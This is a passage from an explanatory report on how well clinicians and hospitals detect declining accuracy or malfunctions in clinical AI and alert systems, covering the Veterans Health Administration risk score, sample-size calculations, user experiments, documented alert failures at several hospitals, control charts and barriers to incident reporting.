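PPV fell by four percentage points between 2016 and 2020 (95% confidence interval 2.8 to 5.1). The false positive rate, the share of veterans without the outcome whom the score flagged, rose from 8.5% to 8.8%. Kolla and colleagues estimate that this rise produced 18,288 more false positives in the final year. These were only about one in 26 of that year's false positives.

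Nearly all of the fall in PPV came from falling prevalence. Because the score always flags the top tenth of veterans, PPV equals sensitivity multiplied by prevalence and divided by 0.10. If sensitivity had stayed at its 2016 level of 48.4%, the drop in prevalence from 3.76% to 2.97% would still have lowered PPV from 18.2% to 14.4%. The score was about as good as before at identifying veterans who would be hospitalized or die, but there were fewer of them, so more of the veterans it flagged had neither outcome.

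Kolla and colleagues also found that 19 of the model's inputs had shifted, many of them related to office visits, telehealth and hospital stays. But retraining the model without the inputs they had linked to drift did not reduce the decline, which fits the explanation based on prevalence. They found no significant drift between 2016 and 2018 and attribute the sharper changes afterwards mainly to the Covid-19 pandemic. The pandemic may not account for all of the decline, because about two-thirds of it had already appeared in the scores from December 2019, and only the last weeks of the 90-day follow-up for those scores overlapped with the pandemic in the United States.

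The simplest measures would not have shown the decline. The score flagged the same share of veterans every year, its overall accuracy was 89.9% in both 2016 and 2020, and its AUC, a measure of ranking, was also stable. The health system tracks the share of high-risk veterans who have a palliative care visit, which was 2.9% in 2018 and 2.8% in 2020 by the researchers' version of that measure. Yet among the flagged veterans who had such a visit, the share who neither died nor went into hospital within 90 days rose from 61% to 69%. Those visits may still have been useful, since palliative care can help people who will live much longer.

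A doctor with 1,000 of these veterans would have about 100 of them flagged at any time. In 2016 about 18 of those 100 would have gone into hospital or died within 90 days, and in 2020 about 14. Chance alone would often change that number by four from one year to the next. Kolla and colleagues found the change by analysing old records, and they began that analysis in January 2023, nearly two years after the last of the outcomes. They did not investigate whether any clinician had noticed it.

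### How many patients it takes

A standard formula gives the number of flagged patients, *n*, that someone would need to follow in order to detect a fall in PPV from *p₀* to *p₁*:

n = [z₁√(p₀(1−p₀)) + z₂√(p₁(1−p₁))]² / (p₀−p₁)²

The value of *z₁* sets the risk of wrongly concluding that PPV has fallen, and *z₂* sets the chance of detecting a real fall. For a 5% risk (a one-sided test), *z₁* is 1.645, and for an 80% chance, *z₂* is 0.842. With the veterans' figures of 18.3% and 14.3%, the numerator is (1.645 × 0.387 + 0.842 × 0.350)², or about 0.87. Dividing by 0.04² gives about 540.

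A clinician who sees five flagged patients a week would need about two years to see 540, plus 90 days to learn the last patients' outcomes. The San Diego nurses, who averaged 1.65 sepsis alerts a month, would need 27 years to see that many. The same formula applies to the declines in the hypothetical hospital.

| Decline | Whose outcomes the clinician needs | Number needed |
|---|---|---|
| Veterans' PPV, 18.3% to 14.3% | Flagged patients | 540 |
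| Invented hospital's PPV after the fall in sensitivity, 21.9% to 17.4% | Flagged patients | 490 |
| Invented hospital's PPV after sepsis became rarer, 21.9% to 9.8% | Flagged patients | 60 |
| Invented hospital's sensitivity, 80% to 60% | Septic patients, flagged or not | 29 |

The second and fourth rows describe the same decline. Someone who follows flagged patients needs about 490 of them to detect it, while someone who knows about every septic patient needs only 29. The hospital has 100 septic patients among its 2,000, so it could detect the decline quickly if it checked every septic patient against the tool's output. An individual clinician has five septic patients and is unlikely to hear about the ones the tool missed.

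These numbers are optimistic for a clinician working from memory, because they assume that the clinician knows the original PPV exactly, forgets nothing and learns every outcome. A clinician who has to estimate the original PPV from experience would need to see about 1,050 flagged patients before the decline in PPV among the veterans, and another 1,050 after it, to detect the change. At five a week, that takes about eight years.

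Gradual declines are even harder to detect. The formula assumes that PPV falls all at once and stays down. If PPV instead fell steadily from 18.3% to 14.3% over two years, it would average 16.3% across a clinician's flagged patients from those years. Detecting that two-point drop from 18.3% takes about 2,200 flagged patients, because halving the size of a change roughly quadruples the number needed. A clinician whose expectations adjust as PPV falls may never have a fixed baseline to compare with.

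The four systems Kopanitsa followed declined in this gradual way. The sepsis model's AUC was 0.80 in validation, 0.79 in the first six months of use and 0.75 after that. For a random pair of patients, one who developed sepsis and one who did not, the model gave the septic patient the higher score 80% of the time in validation and 75% of the time after the first six months. Clinicians never see patients paired in this way, and a difference of five pairs in 100 would be hard to spot even if they did.

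A clinician who reacted to less evidence would detect real declines sooner, but would also raise more false alarms. Even if each clinician had only a 5% risk of a false alarm, there would be a 64% chance that at least one of 20 clinicians independently testing an unchanged tool would conclude it had got worse. A hospital that investigated every suspicion would spend much of its time on tools that were fine, but waiting for several clinicians to agree could take years. If the 20 clinicians pooled their results, they would reach 540 flagged patients in less than six weeks, although someone would still have to find out what had happened to each patient.

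### Experiments on noticing a change

No published experiment appears to have directly tested whether clinicians notice an unannounced change in an AI tool's accuracy. The experiment in which pharmacists checked pill bottles came closest, but the AI's average accuracy did not change. A few experiments with people who weren't clinicians have changed an AI without telling them, and only one directly asked participants whether it had changed.

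In that experiment, 252 people recruited online tried to identify soldiers in photographs from the American Civil War (Mohanty, Lim and Luther, 2025, *What Lies Beneath?*). Each participant worked through eight photographs, one at a time, using a face-recognition model that gave a ranked list of possible matches. For each photograph, the software chose at random between a model from 2017 and a much better one from 2021. After every photograph except the first, participants judged whether they had just used the same model as for the previous photograph.

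Participants correctly judged whether the model had changed 48.9% of the time, about what they would have achieved by guessing. They said it had changed in 57% of cases where it had and in 62% of cases where it had not. Yet the old model returned an average of 378 possible matches and the new one only 20, and participants could see both counts side by side when they made the comparison.

Participants judged the model mainly by how accurate its results seemed, which also depends on the photograph. Clinicians have the same problem, because a run of difficult patients can make a good tool look bad. Individual participants could not reliably detect the change of model, but when Mohanty and colleagues averaged the accuracy ratings from all 2,016 searches, the newer model was rated higher, even though participants did not know which one they were using.

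Other experiments changed an AI's reliability and measured how people responded. Holland, Perry and Neyedli (2024), in *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation*, had 80 online participants judge whether images contained more blue or more orange, then offered them an automated recommendation. Over 300 images, the aid's reliability fell in steps from 100% to 50%, which is no better than chance, for one group and rose from 50% to 100% for the other. Participants' stated trust did not change significantly in either group.

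Participants did become a little less willing to switch to the aid's answer as it got worse, and a little more willing as it got better. The trend within each group was weak, but the difference between the groups was statistically significant. If clinicians behave the same way, they may start to reject more of a tool's bad advice, one case at a time, without ever concluding that the tool has declined.

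Holland and Neyedli (2025), in *The Influence of Performance Feedback on Trust and Self-Confidence*, repeated the experiment with another 80 people and gave them the correct answer after every image. Trust still did not follow reliability, which suggests that the earlier result was not simply due to a lack of feedback. Participants who started with a reliable aid trusted it more throughout, even after it became useless, and their own performance declined along with the aid's. Participants might have done better if the researchers had asked them how often the aid was right.

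People may not act on a tool's reliability even when it is displayed. In *Adaptive trust calibration for human-AI collaboration* (Okamura and Yamada, 2020), participants guided a simulated drone that looked for potholes and could either accept its automatic inspection or examine the road image themselves. Bad weather cut the drone's reliability from 90% to 50%. A gauge on the screen showed the change, but participants who relied too much on the drone kept doing so unless they also received a prompt, such as a warning sign.

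People do respond when an AI suddenly gets much worse, but not always enough. *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance* (Liu, 2026) reanalysed an experiment in which 100 people chose chess moves with an AI's help. For some of them, the share of good suggestions fell from 80% to 20% after 20 of the 30 moves. Before the drop, this group made good moves 70% of the time. That fell to 21% over the next five moves, then rose to 33% over the last five. The moves they chose before seeing the AI's suggestion got no worse, so the decline came from following bad advice they could have ignored.

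A player who can tell which suggestions were good should be able to detect that collapse after only four of them. The chance that no more than one of the four is good is under 3% at 80% accuracy, but 82% at 20% accuracy. Yet of the 48 players Liu analysed individually, only four had recovered to at least 90% of their earlier performance by the last five moves.

The participants in all of these studies had no particular expertise in the task, had little at stake, and used the AI for about an hour at most. A radiologist can judge an AI's mark against years of training, and may notice a change that a member of the public would miss. But most clinicians see fewer outputs in a day than these participants did, learn the right answer later or never, and have other work to do. The experiments suggest that people are unlikely to notice moderate changes automatically, but they can't show how often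 clinicians would notice them.

### Declines that one clinician can see

Clinicians can notice some faults from a single case. The formula measures how long it takes to notice an increase in an error that already happens regularly, but a working tool hardly ever makes an absurd error. Suppose one in 10,000 alerts from a working sepsis tool is for a patient who has already gone home, compared with one in 50 from a broken tool. An alert from the broken tool is then 200 times as likely to be this kind of error, so a nurse who sees one has good reason to report it immediately.

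Experiments support the idea that people notice striking errors quickly. *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty* (2023) had people bet on whether an AI's answers were correct, and varied the number of confidently wrong answers from one to nine. Participants bet less as the number of these errors rose, but after a certain point further errors made little difference, so a few conspicuous errors can cause most of the loss of trust.

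Sudden changes are also easier for clinicians to notice because they happen on a particular day. If alerts double the morning after a software upgrade, staff can compare that day with the one before while they remember both, and the upgrade is an obvious possible cause. Everyone on the ward meets the problem at the same time, so they can compare notes. With a gradual decline, one nurse may become suspicious in March and another in September, and each may find that their colleagues have noticed nothing.

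A clinician may also see a problem that doesn't show in the hospital's averages. Suppose the invented hospital's whole fall in sensitivity happens on one cancer ward, after the ward changes how it records temperatures. Five of the 20 clinicians work there and look after 25 of the septic patients. The tool used to flag 20 of those 25 and now flags none. The figures for the whole hospital are still 345 alerts, a PPV of 17% and 40 missed patients, as in the earlier scenario.

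The five clinicians, however, each go from four true alerts to none, and from one missed septic patient to five, while the other 15 see no change. If a clinician normally averages four true alerts, the chance of getting none through bad luck is under 2%, and the chance of all five getting none is far smaller. The five also care for their patients long enough to see who becomes septic, so they might well notice within weeks that the tool had stopped working for their patients, while someone watching the hospital's overall PPV would see only a modest dip.

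This advantage depends on the affected patients being in one place. If the tool failed in people with a particular kidney disease, for example, the same 25 patients could be scattered through the hospital, and each clinician would see only one or two of them. The pattern would be almost impossible to notice at the bedside, though easy to find in the hospital's records. Sánchez concludes from an external validation and an audit that deployed models can perform poorly or inequitably without anyone noticing during use.

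Clinicians also know things that are not directly visible in the data. In Kopanitsa's two acute-care systems, the inputs that increasingly went missing included recent vital signs, pending laboratory results and parts of the record that staff had not yet completed. Ward nurses know when they are entering observations late because two colleagues are off sick, or when the laboratory has a backlog. They may not be able to tell that a tool's sensitivity has fallen from 80% to 60%, but they could explain why a score looks too low for a particular patient.

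## Who noticed documented failures, and how long it took

Users of a failing hospital tool sometimes report the problem within hours and sometimes miss it for years. The best-documented cases involve rule-based alerts, because investigators can work out exactly what each rule should have done and when it stopped doing it. Machine-learning cases are fewer and harder to interpret.

### Four malfunctions in Boston

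Wright, Hickman and colleagues (2016), in *Analysis of clinical decision support system malfunctions*, investigated four malfunctions of rule-based alerts at Brigham and Women's Hospital. They estimated how many alerts each malfunction added or suppressed by fitting a trend to the daily counts from when the alert was working, allowing for weekends, and comparing it with the actual counts.

One alert reminded clinicians to order a yearly thyroid test for patients taking amiodarone, a heart-rhythm drug that can disturb the thyroid. In November 2009, the record system's internal code for the drug changed from 40 to 7099, but nobody updated the alert's rule. Patients already on the drug kept the old code, so their alerts continued. New patients got the new code, which the rule did not match, but their first alerts would not have been due for a year. The malfunction therefore had no visible effect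 for a year, and then the number of alerts fell slowly as patients with the old code stopped taking the drug.

In February 2013, one of the researchers chose this alert as an example while demonstrating the record system. It did not appear for several test patients who should have triggered it. The hospital fixed the rule the next day. Over more than three years, about 9,800 alerts, 29% of the expected number, had failed to fire.

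That chance discovery led the team to chart the daily counts of all 201 active alerts. One chart stood out immediately because an alert that prompted clinicians to test two-year-olds for lead had stopped firing in 2009 and resumed in 2011, while similar alerts for children aged one, three and four had continued as normal. Someone, apparently by mistake, had added two conditions to the rule, one about the child's sex and one about smoking, and left both blank. The system treated a blank condition as false, so the rule could never fire. Over 850 days, the alert failed to fire about 177,000 times. Far fewer children were affected, because the alert could fire several times in one visit.

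Somebody eventually removed the two conditions without recording why, and may have noticed the fault or fixed it by accident. The log where staff were supposed to record every change had no entry for the rule after 2006, and the automatic log was also faulty. The researchers had to restore old backup tapes to find out what had happened.

Users noticed the other two malfunctions at once. In one, programmers tidied the code that handled reminders during a software upgrade, without expecting to change how it worked. Reminders then appeared for patients they did not fit, often repeatedly. A healthy two-month-old boy's record filled with reminders to order mammograms, Pap smears and cholesterol tests. The system produced 1.24 million alerts instead of about 381,000. Many users reported the problem immediately, and the hospital fixed it within a few days.

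The last malfunction affected an alert that suggested aspirin or another antiplatelet drug for patients with coronary artery disease who were not taking one. The rule relied on a separate service to identify antiplatelet drugs. After the server restarted, a database fault stopped the service from identifying any drug as an antiplatelet, so the alert appeared even for patients already taking aspirin. Users began reporting the problem almost immediately, but the teams involved took 19 days to trace and fix the fault. In that time the alert fired 94,343 times instead of about 24,800.

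Wright and colleagues were surprised to find that users often knew about malfunctions that the hospital's safety leaders and software developers were mostly unaware of.

### How hospitals learn of malfunctions

To find out whether other hospitals had similar problems, Wright and colleagues surveyed chief medical information officers, who are usually doctors in charge of a hospital's clinical software. Of the 29 who replied, 27 knew of at least one malfunction, and 19 said malfunctions happened at least once a year. Asked how they had found them, 24 mentioned reports from users and 14 had noticed a problem while using the system themselves. Only nine mentioned testing, and six mentioned reviews of the alerts' performance. None was totally confident that their safeguards would catch every malfunction before it reached users, and 18 were not very confident or not at all confident.

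The researchers recruited through a professional mailing list, so officers who had experienced malfunctions may have been more likely to reply. The answers also cover only malfunctions that somebody had found. A hospital that depends on user reports mostly learns of malfunctions its users can see, so the survey does not show that users catch most malfunctions.

A systematic search at Oregon Health & Science University suggests that users can miss malfunctioning alerts. Kassakian, Yackel and colleagues (2017), in *Clinical decisions support malfunctions in a commercial electronic health record*, examined five years of alert counts for 226 rules, covering 8,300 alert-months (one alert-month is one rule active for one month). An expert looked at a chart of each rule's alert counts and picked out 21 that seemed odd. Four were malfunctions, eight had innocent explanations and nine remained unexplained.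 Neither users nor the hospital's analysts had previously identified any of the four malfunctions.

In three of the four failures, alerts did not fire when they should have. One of these alerts was meant to direct doctors to a set of standard orders when they prescribed enoxaparin, a drug that prevents blood clots. It fired only when a doctor chose a dummy entry in the drug list. In 2015, routine maintenance made the real entry available as well. Doctors then chose the real one, and the number of alerts fell from between 60 and 100 a month to fewer than ten.

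Another alert reminded staff to give patients their flu vaccine before discharge. An analyst had to switch it on by hand before each flu season, but in two different years the analyst was on leave and nobody else did it. The third alert warned staff at a blood-cancer clinic when a patient had no recent height measurement, which is needed to calculate many chemotherapy doses. It stopped in 2014 because the clinic's entry in the record system was no longer active. These entries are mainly for billing and scheduling, and can change when nothing visible has changed at the clinic.

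The fourth malfunction was an excess of alerts that nobody had reported. In October 2010, someone edited Portland's own alert about antiplatelet drugs. The edit should have reduced the number of alerts, but the count at least doubled from about 200 a month. It later fell to slightly below its old level, and nobody could explain either change.

Kassakian and colleagues estimate that a hospital with more than 200 such alerts would find one or two malfunctions a year. The true number could be higher if some of the nine unexplained charts also reflected malfunctions. *Clinical decision support malfunctions related to medication routes* (Wright, Nelson and colleagues, 2022) describes nine similar faults from several organisations. All nine were connected with how a patient receives a drug, and they included both excess and missing alerts.

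### Reading a firing-rate chart

Kassakian and colleagues also tested whether a statistical method could replace the expert's eye. A control chart plots the number of alerts in each week or month around the average, with limits that show how far chance alone should move it. For counts like these, the standard deviation is roughly the square root of the average. An alert that averages 100 a month therefore has a standard deviation of 10, and its monthly count should nearly always fall between 70 and 130, which is three standard deviations either side. The researchers treated any of four patterns as a sign of trouble:

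- one count more than three standard deviations from the average
- two out of three consecutive counts more than two standard deviations away, on the same side
- eight or more consecutive counts on the same side of the average
- six or more consecutive counts that steadily rise or fall.

The first pattern detects an alert that stops firing or suddenly fires twice as often. The third can detect a small but lasting shift, such as a fall from 100 alerts a month to 93, even if no single month looks unusual.

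The method suited only 154 of the 226 rules, because the others had no stable period for a baseline. Those 154 included 19 of the 21 rules whose charts the expert had found odd, and the method flagged 18 of those 19, a sensitivity of 95%. It flagged 62 rules in total, for a positive predictive value of 29% (18 of 62).

Both figures measure agreement with the expert, not success at finding malfunctions. Only three of the 62 flagged rules were confirmed malfunctions. Another eight were among the unexplained cases, and nobody investigated the 44 that the expert had considered normal. The fourth malfunction was in the flu vaccine alert, a rule that the method could not handle.

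Hospitals can chart AI alerts in the same way, but the charts are much better at revealing a tool that stops sending alerts or sends far too many than one that becomes less accurate. Suppose the invented hospital admits 2,000 patients a month and averages 365 sepsis alerts, with a monthly standard deviation of about 19. The fall in sensitivity described earlier would lower the average to 345, a drop of about one standard deviation, so the chart might not signal a change for most of a year. Counting a language model's drafts would reveal even less, because the model produces a draft whether or not the contents are right.

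### Sepsis alerts during Covid-19

In the clearest case of users noticing trouble with a machine-learning tool, nurses at the University of Michigan reported too many alerts from Epic's sepsis tool. The hospital switched the alerts off in April 2020, between three and four weeks after it admitted its first Covid-19 patient.

In *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) later counted the same model's alerts at Michigan and three other health systems. The table gives daily figures for all 24 hospitals combined, by week, with weeks counted from each hospital's first Covid-19 case.

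| Week beginning | Patients in hospital | Alerts per day | Share of patients with an alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 weeks before first case | 10,159 | 953 | 9% |
| First case | 9,830 | 921 | 9% |
| 1 week after | 8,593 | 911 | 11% |
| 2 weeks after | 6,861 | 1,042 | 15% |
| 3 weeks after | 6,634 | 1,363 | 21% |
| 5 weeks after | 6,536 | 1,504 | 23% |

Hospitals had cancelled planned operations, so the remaining patients were sicker on average, which would have raised the share with an alert. But the total number of alerts also rose, and was 43% higher three weeks after the first case than three weeks before it. Losing healthier patients could not have caused that increase, so the patients admitted during the pandemic must have triggered more alerts than those they replaced.

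The total did not rise until the third week of the pandemic. If Michigan followed the same course as the average hospital, its nurses complained and the hospital switched off the alerts within about two weeks of a visible increase. That is much faster than in the case of the Boston thyroid alert.

It is less clear what the nurses had noticed. Finlayson and colleagues call the alerts spurious, but the study of 24 hospitals did not measure accuracy. The model's PPV may have fallen, or the alerts may have been as accurate as before but grown too numerous for the nurses to handle. Even correct alerts may have been unhelpful, because many hospitals had designed their response to sepsis around bacterial infections. Either way, the complaints gave the hospital good reason to review the tool, but they are weak evidence that nurses can tell when a tool has become less accurate.

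### The sepsis cases that the model missed

Researchers found a more serious weakness in the same model by checking old records. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) examined 38,455 stays at Michigan's hospital between December 2018 and October 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of them. The model flagged 6,971 stays, but only 843 of those involved sepsis, so it missed 67% of the sepsis cases and 88% of its flags were false alarms.

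The model's AUC was 0.63, while Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* attributes the gap to different definitions of sepsis. Epic used cases that hospitals had billed as sepsis, and dated its onset from when a clinician acted on it, for example by ordering antibiotics. The researchers used clinical criteria closer to the US government's, and left out scores from after a clinician had intervened.

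A model built on clinicians' actions tends to find patients whom clinicians are already treating. The Epic model flagged only 183 septic patients who had not received timely antibiotics, or 7% of all patients with sepsis. Such a model can seem better at the bedside than it is, because it tends to agree with clinicians and miss the same patients they do.

The model seems to have performed poorly in Michigan throughout the period studied, so this was not degradation. But users had as much opportunity to notice as they would have had after a decline. In April 2020, the nurses reported too many alerts. A study published in June 2021 revealed the missed patients, two and a half years after the first of the stays it examined.

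More than 100 organisations were still using Epic's original model in August 2025. Epic had released a second version in 2022, which outperformed the original at all four health systems in the later study by Wong and colleagues. The original may work better for some organisations than it did in Michigan, since its AUC in the later study ranged from 0.65 to 0.84, although that study also defined sepsis differently.

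### Imaging tools after equipment and software changes

Imaging departments often replace scanners and update software, and either change can stop an AI tool from working. *State of the AI* (Cook, Klug and colleagues, 2026) describes 17 tools that the Mayo Clinic built for its own radiology departments. Together, the tools run more than 10,000 times a week, but weekly runs dropped to zero for two of them.

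One of the two tools maps nerve fibres in the brain from MRI scans, and runs about 29 times a week on average. Someone had changed the description attached to the relevant images, so the software that sends images to each tool no longer recognised them. The other tool outlines the prostate for radiotherapy planning, and changes to the hospital's computer systems had cut off its supply of images. The Mayo team noticed both problems from control charts and a weekly email listing the number of runs. The team retired the prostate tool because another model was already available.

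The team began monitoring its tools systematically in 2024. Before then, radiologists often told the team when results were missing, because they could not finish their reports without them.

Staff noticed individual failures of another Mayo tool, but not what they had in common. The tool outlines head and neck arteries on CT scans, and specialists correct the outline and use it to produce 3D images. When it failed, they had to start from scratch, which raised the median turnaround from 19 minutes to 44. They often reported the failures, but each case looked different, and the monthly failure rate rose through much of 2024.

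At the annual review, the team compared the failed scans and found that many came from new photon-counting CT scanners, which often produced larger images and thinner slices than the tool could process. The team stopped sending such images to the tool and began work on a new model. The specialists had strong reasons to notice and report each failure, but the hospital took months to identify the cause.

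Other failures occurred when a tool had no users who could notice them. De Vries and colleagues discovered the jump in the Scottish AI reader's recall rate when they ran the AI on old mammograms. With a separate threshold for each version of the X-ray software, the AI would have recalled women with 277 of the 303 cancers that screening had found. The fault could therefore be corrected, but only by someone who knew about the software upgrade.

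In the British trial of Google's mammography AI, clinicians did not act on the output either, but the team had planned an early check. After about two weeks, the AI would have recalled 11.3% of women at one screening service and 12.3% at another, compared with 3.8% and 5.3% for the first human reader. The team changed the thresholds, and the AI's rates fell to 6.7% and 10%. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* also reports that the mix of women screened varied so much from week to week that drift would be hard to detect.

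Researchers have found further cases in past data. Finlayson and colleagues cite a model that predicted death in intensive care from laboratory tests and vital signs, and suddenly became less accurate when the software that recorded those measurements changed. *The impact of updated imaging software* compares models that diagnose breast cancer from ultrasound images. Some still performed well after an update to the imaging software, while others did badly. These studies show that an update can make a model perform worse, but not whether clinicians would have noticed.

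### Do users report excess alerts and overlook missing ones?

The table lists the cases for which there is some record of who noticed. The first eight are rule-based.

| Failure | Excess or missing | Who noticed | Time to discovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boston, thyroid test | Missing | Researcher, by chance | 3 years 3 months |
| Boston, lead test | Missing | Researchers, from charts | Silent for 850 days; found after it had resumed |
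| Boston, all reminders | Excess | Many users | Immediate |
| Boston, antiplatelet drugs | Excess | Users | Almost immediate; 19 days to fix |
| Portland, enoxaparin orders | Missing | Researchers, from charts | Not reported; began in 2015 |
| Portland, flu vaccine | Missing | Researchers, from charts | At least 3 years after the first missed season |
| Portland, patient height | Missing | Researchers, from charts | At least a year |
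| Portland, antiplatelet drugs | Excess | Researchers, from charts | At least 4 years |
| Michigan, sepsis model in 2020 | Excess | Nurses | Less than 4 weeks after first Covid-19 admission |
| Michigan, sepsis model in 2018–19 | Both | Researchers, from records | Published after 2.5 years |
| Mayo, nerve-fibre and prostate tools | Missing | Monitoring team | Not reported; counts arrive weekly |
| Mayo, artery tool | Missing | Specialists (single failures); annual review (cause) | Months to find the cause |
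| Britain, Google's mammography AI | Excess | Study team | About 2 weeks |

Among the eight rule-based malfunctions, users are known to have reported two of the three cases of excess alerts and none of the five cases of missing alerts. This fits the idea that people report excess alerts and overlook missing ones, but chance could easily explain a difference this small. If users had reported two of the eight malfunctions at random, both would have been cases of excess alerts 11% of the time (3 of the 28 possible pairs).

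The size of a failure also matters. Users complained at once about Boston's antiplatelet malfunction, which added about 3,700 alerts a day, but nobody complained about Portland's malfunction, which added about seven. Size does not explain why there was no recorded complaint about the lead alert, which was missing about 208 times a day for more than two years. During the pandemic, when Michigan's nurses complained, the 24 hospitals together had only 410 more sepsis alerts a day than before, an average of about 17 each. Michigan's own increase may have been well above that average, so the comparison is rough.

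Users' expectations probably explain more than either size or direction. Mayo's radiologists noticed missing results because they were waiting for them. A doctor examining a two-year-old was not waiting for a reminder to test for lead, and the reminder is most useful to a doctor who has forgotten the test. Doctors are not waiting for most sepsis alerts either. If a language model that drafts notes produced no draft, a doctor would notice at once, but the doctor might not notice if the drafts began to leave out allergies.

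The published cases are also a biased sample, because undetected failures can't be published. Suppose a hospital has ten malfunctions that cause excess alerts and ten that cause missing ones, and users report eight of the first kind and one of the second. If nobody searches for the rest, the hospital will know of only those nine. It may conclude that missing alerts are rare and that its users catch every malfunction, when they have caught fewer than half.

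Both cases of missing alerts in Boston might have stayed unknown if the researcher had chosen a different example for the demonstration. A search of every rule, as in Portland, avoids that problem but tends to miss brief malfunctions. For example, if a fault tripled an alert's count for two days before users reported it and staff fixed it, the month's total would rise by only about 13%. Portland's users may therefore have reported other malfunctions that barely showed on the charts, so the finding that they reported none of the four probably understates how much they notice.

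Undiscovered failures may be more common among machine-learning tools because many hospitals are not yet looking for them. *How Do Radiologists Currently Monitor AI in Radiology* (Chow, Lee and Wu, 2025) reports interviews with 16 radiologists who had experience of AI or an interest in it. Ten were not monitoring any AI, largely because their projects were still at an early stage. *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, a 2026 radiology study, describes current monitoring as often relying on informal feedback, occasional audits and incident reports.

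Machine-learning tools can also fail without any change in the number of alerts, as the Veterans Health Administration's score did. In Michigan before the pandemic, the sepsis model flagged 18% of hospital stays, so nurses saw alerts regularly even though the model missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis.

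## Overrides, comments and incident reports as signs of failure

A user who notices that a tool has failed still has to tell someone who can repair it. At Brigham and Women's Hospital, users often knew about malfunctions when safety leaders and developers did not. But a hospital or regulator can look for signs of failure in records of the alerts users dismiss, the comments they type when dismissing them and the incident reports they occasionally file.

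### Why users don't report problems

Schwappach, Hautz and colleagues (2026), in *Patient safety incidents associated with EMR use*, asked Swiss physicians whether their electronic record system had put a patient at risk in the previous four weeks. Of the 1,933 who completed the survey, 398 said it had. Many had told a colleague (41%) or a supervisor (35%), but half had not used any formal channel, such as the incident-reporting system or the IT department, and 17.6% had told nobody. The survey was not about AI, and only about one in ten invited physicians took part.

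Physicians formally reported 70.5% of incidents involving crashes, slow performance and similar faults, but only 45.4% of those involving orders and alerts and 29.7% of those involving confusing design. They would probably report a decline in a risk score's accuracy less often than a crash, because a crash is clearly the computer's fault, while an inaccurate score is much easier to attribute to an unusual patient.

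People often don't report a problem because it seems too small. *Drug administration errors among anaesthesia providers in South Africa* (2024) gives the reasons of 114 anaesthesia providers who had never reported a drug error. About 62% said the error was not serious enough, and the same share said it had not affected the patient. While 26% did not know how to report it, fewer mentioned embarrassment (14%), legal action (8%), paperwork (7%) or blame (4%). These were the providers' own errors, and some may have been reluctant to admit fear. Still, a false alert that a nurse safely dismisses is the kind of harmless event that most of them would not have reported.

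Effort may discourage more people than the 7% who mentioned paperwork. *Real-Time User Feedback to Support Clinical Decision Support System Improvement* (Rubins, McCoy and colleagues, 2022) describes two American health systems, Mass General Brigham and Vanderbilt University Medical Center, that gave users two ways to comment on an alert. They could type in a box while overriding it, or click a smiling, neutral or frowning face that opened a feedback form. Users left 623,270 comments in the box and 2,639 on the form, or 236 times as many in the box. The researchers think the box was more popular because it was part of the normal workflow. These totals exaggerate the difference in feedback, because many comments in the box were notes about the patient.

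Some users report a problem and hear nothing back. One Swiss physician had reported a fault through the incident-reporting system and to technical support, "but no response or improvement followed". *Reporting adverse events related to medical devices* (2019) covers 297 nurses at a teaching hospital, 198 of whom had experienced an equipment failure. Only 44 had ever reported one, and 31 had received feedback from their superiors. If those 31 were among the 44, most nurses who reported a failure got a reply. Lack of awareness was the more obvious barrier, since 195 of the 297 did not know a national reporting system existed.

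A report also needs to reach someone who can act on it. In *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support*, staff at the Brigham said that changing an alert could take months because requests passed from one committee to another. The information systems team reviewed alerts with very low acceptance rates, usually 1% or less, but the committees that had approved them were often reluctant to give them up. The hospital retired no more than two a month out of thousands. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* (Al Wahsh, Juskewitch and colleagues, 2025) found that it was unclear who on the clinical side at the Mayo Clinic was responsible for improving an alert after its launch.

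Even people in charge of alerts may not know how users can report problems. One clinical lead at the Brigham, interviewed between September 2023 and March 2024, knew of no channel except the comment box, where most comments were "very angry". But the Brigham belongs to Mass General Brigham, which had put the feedback faces on all its alerts in the period Rubins and colleagues studied, 2019 to 2022. Either the faces were no longer there by the time of the interview or the lead did not know about them.

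Evidence on fear of blame is mostly anecdotal. One physician in the Swiss survey described a "culture of silence" that discouraged or suppressed criticism of the record system. Schwappach and colleagues also point to vendor contracts that restrict what clinicians may share about safety problems, including screenshots. A clinician who acted on a wrong output has another reason to hesitate, because the report would also reveal their own mistake.

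### What a change in the override rate can mean

The software records every override, so counting them doesn't depend on anyone's willingness to report. But the override rate can rise because the tool has got worse, staff are more tired or the patients have changed.

Suppose nurses at the invented hospital normally override 90% of false sepsis alerts and 30% of true ones. The table shows the override rate in three situations.

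| What changes | Override rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 77% |
| The tool's sensitivity falls from 80% to 60% | 80% |
| Tired nurses override 93% of false alerts and 40% of true ones | 81% |
| Sepsis cases fall from 100 to 40 | 84% |

The rate rises most when sepsis becomes rarer, even though the tool and the nurses work as before, and least when the tool starts to miss twice as many septic patients. A hospital that investigated only the largest increases would therefore overlook the rise in missed patients.

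The hospital can narrow down the cause by checking when the rate changed, whose overrides changed and which alerts they were overriding.

| Likely cause | Timing | Users | Alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worse tool | Starts with an update or a change in its data | Everyone who receives the alert | That alert and any that use the same data |
| More tired staff | Follows a rise in workload or in the number of alerts | The most heavily burdened staff | Most alerts those staff receive |
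| Different patients | Follows an outbreak, a season or a new service | Staff who treat those patients | Alerts about the conditions affected |

These patterns are only a guide. A tool's failure on one ward can look like a change in that ward's patients, and a faulty update that floods staff with alerts can also tire them. Someone still has to compare a sample of alerts with the patients' records.

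Al Wahsh and colleagues traced one such change at Mayo by examining pop-up alerts that hospital staff overrode between January and June 2023. Of about 1,500 different alerts, 11 accounted for nearly half of all overrides. Overrides were steady for eight of those alerts but rose sharply for the other three. One of the three warned staff when a patient's isolation precautions did not match the patient's infection, and its overrides jumped in April.

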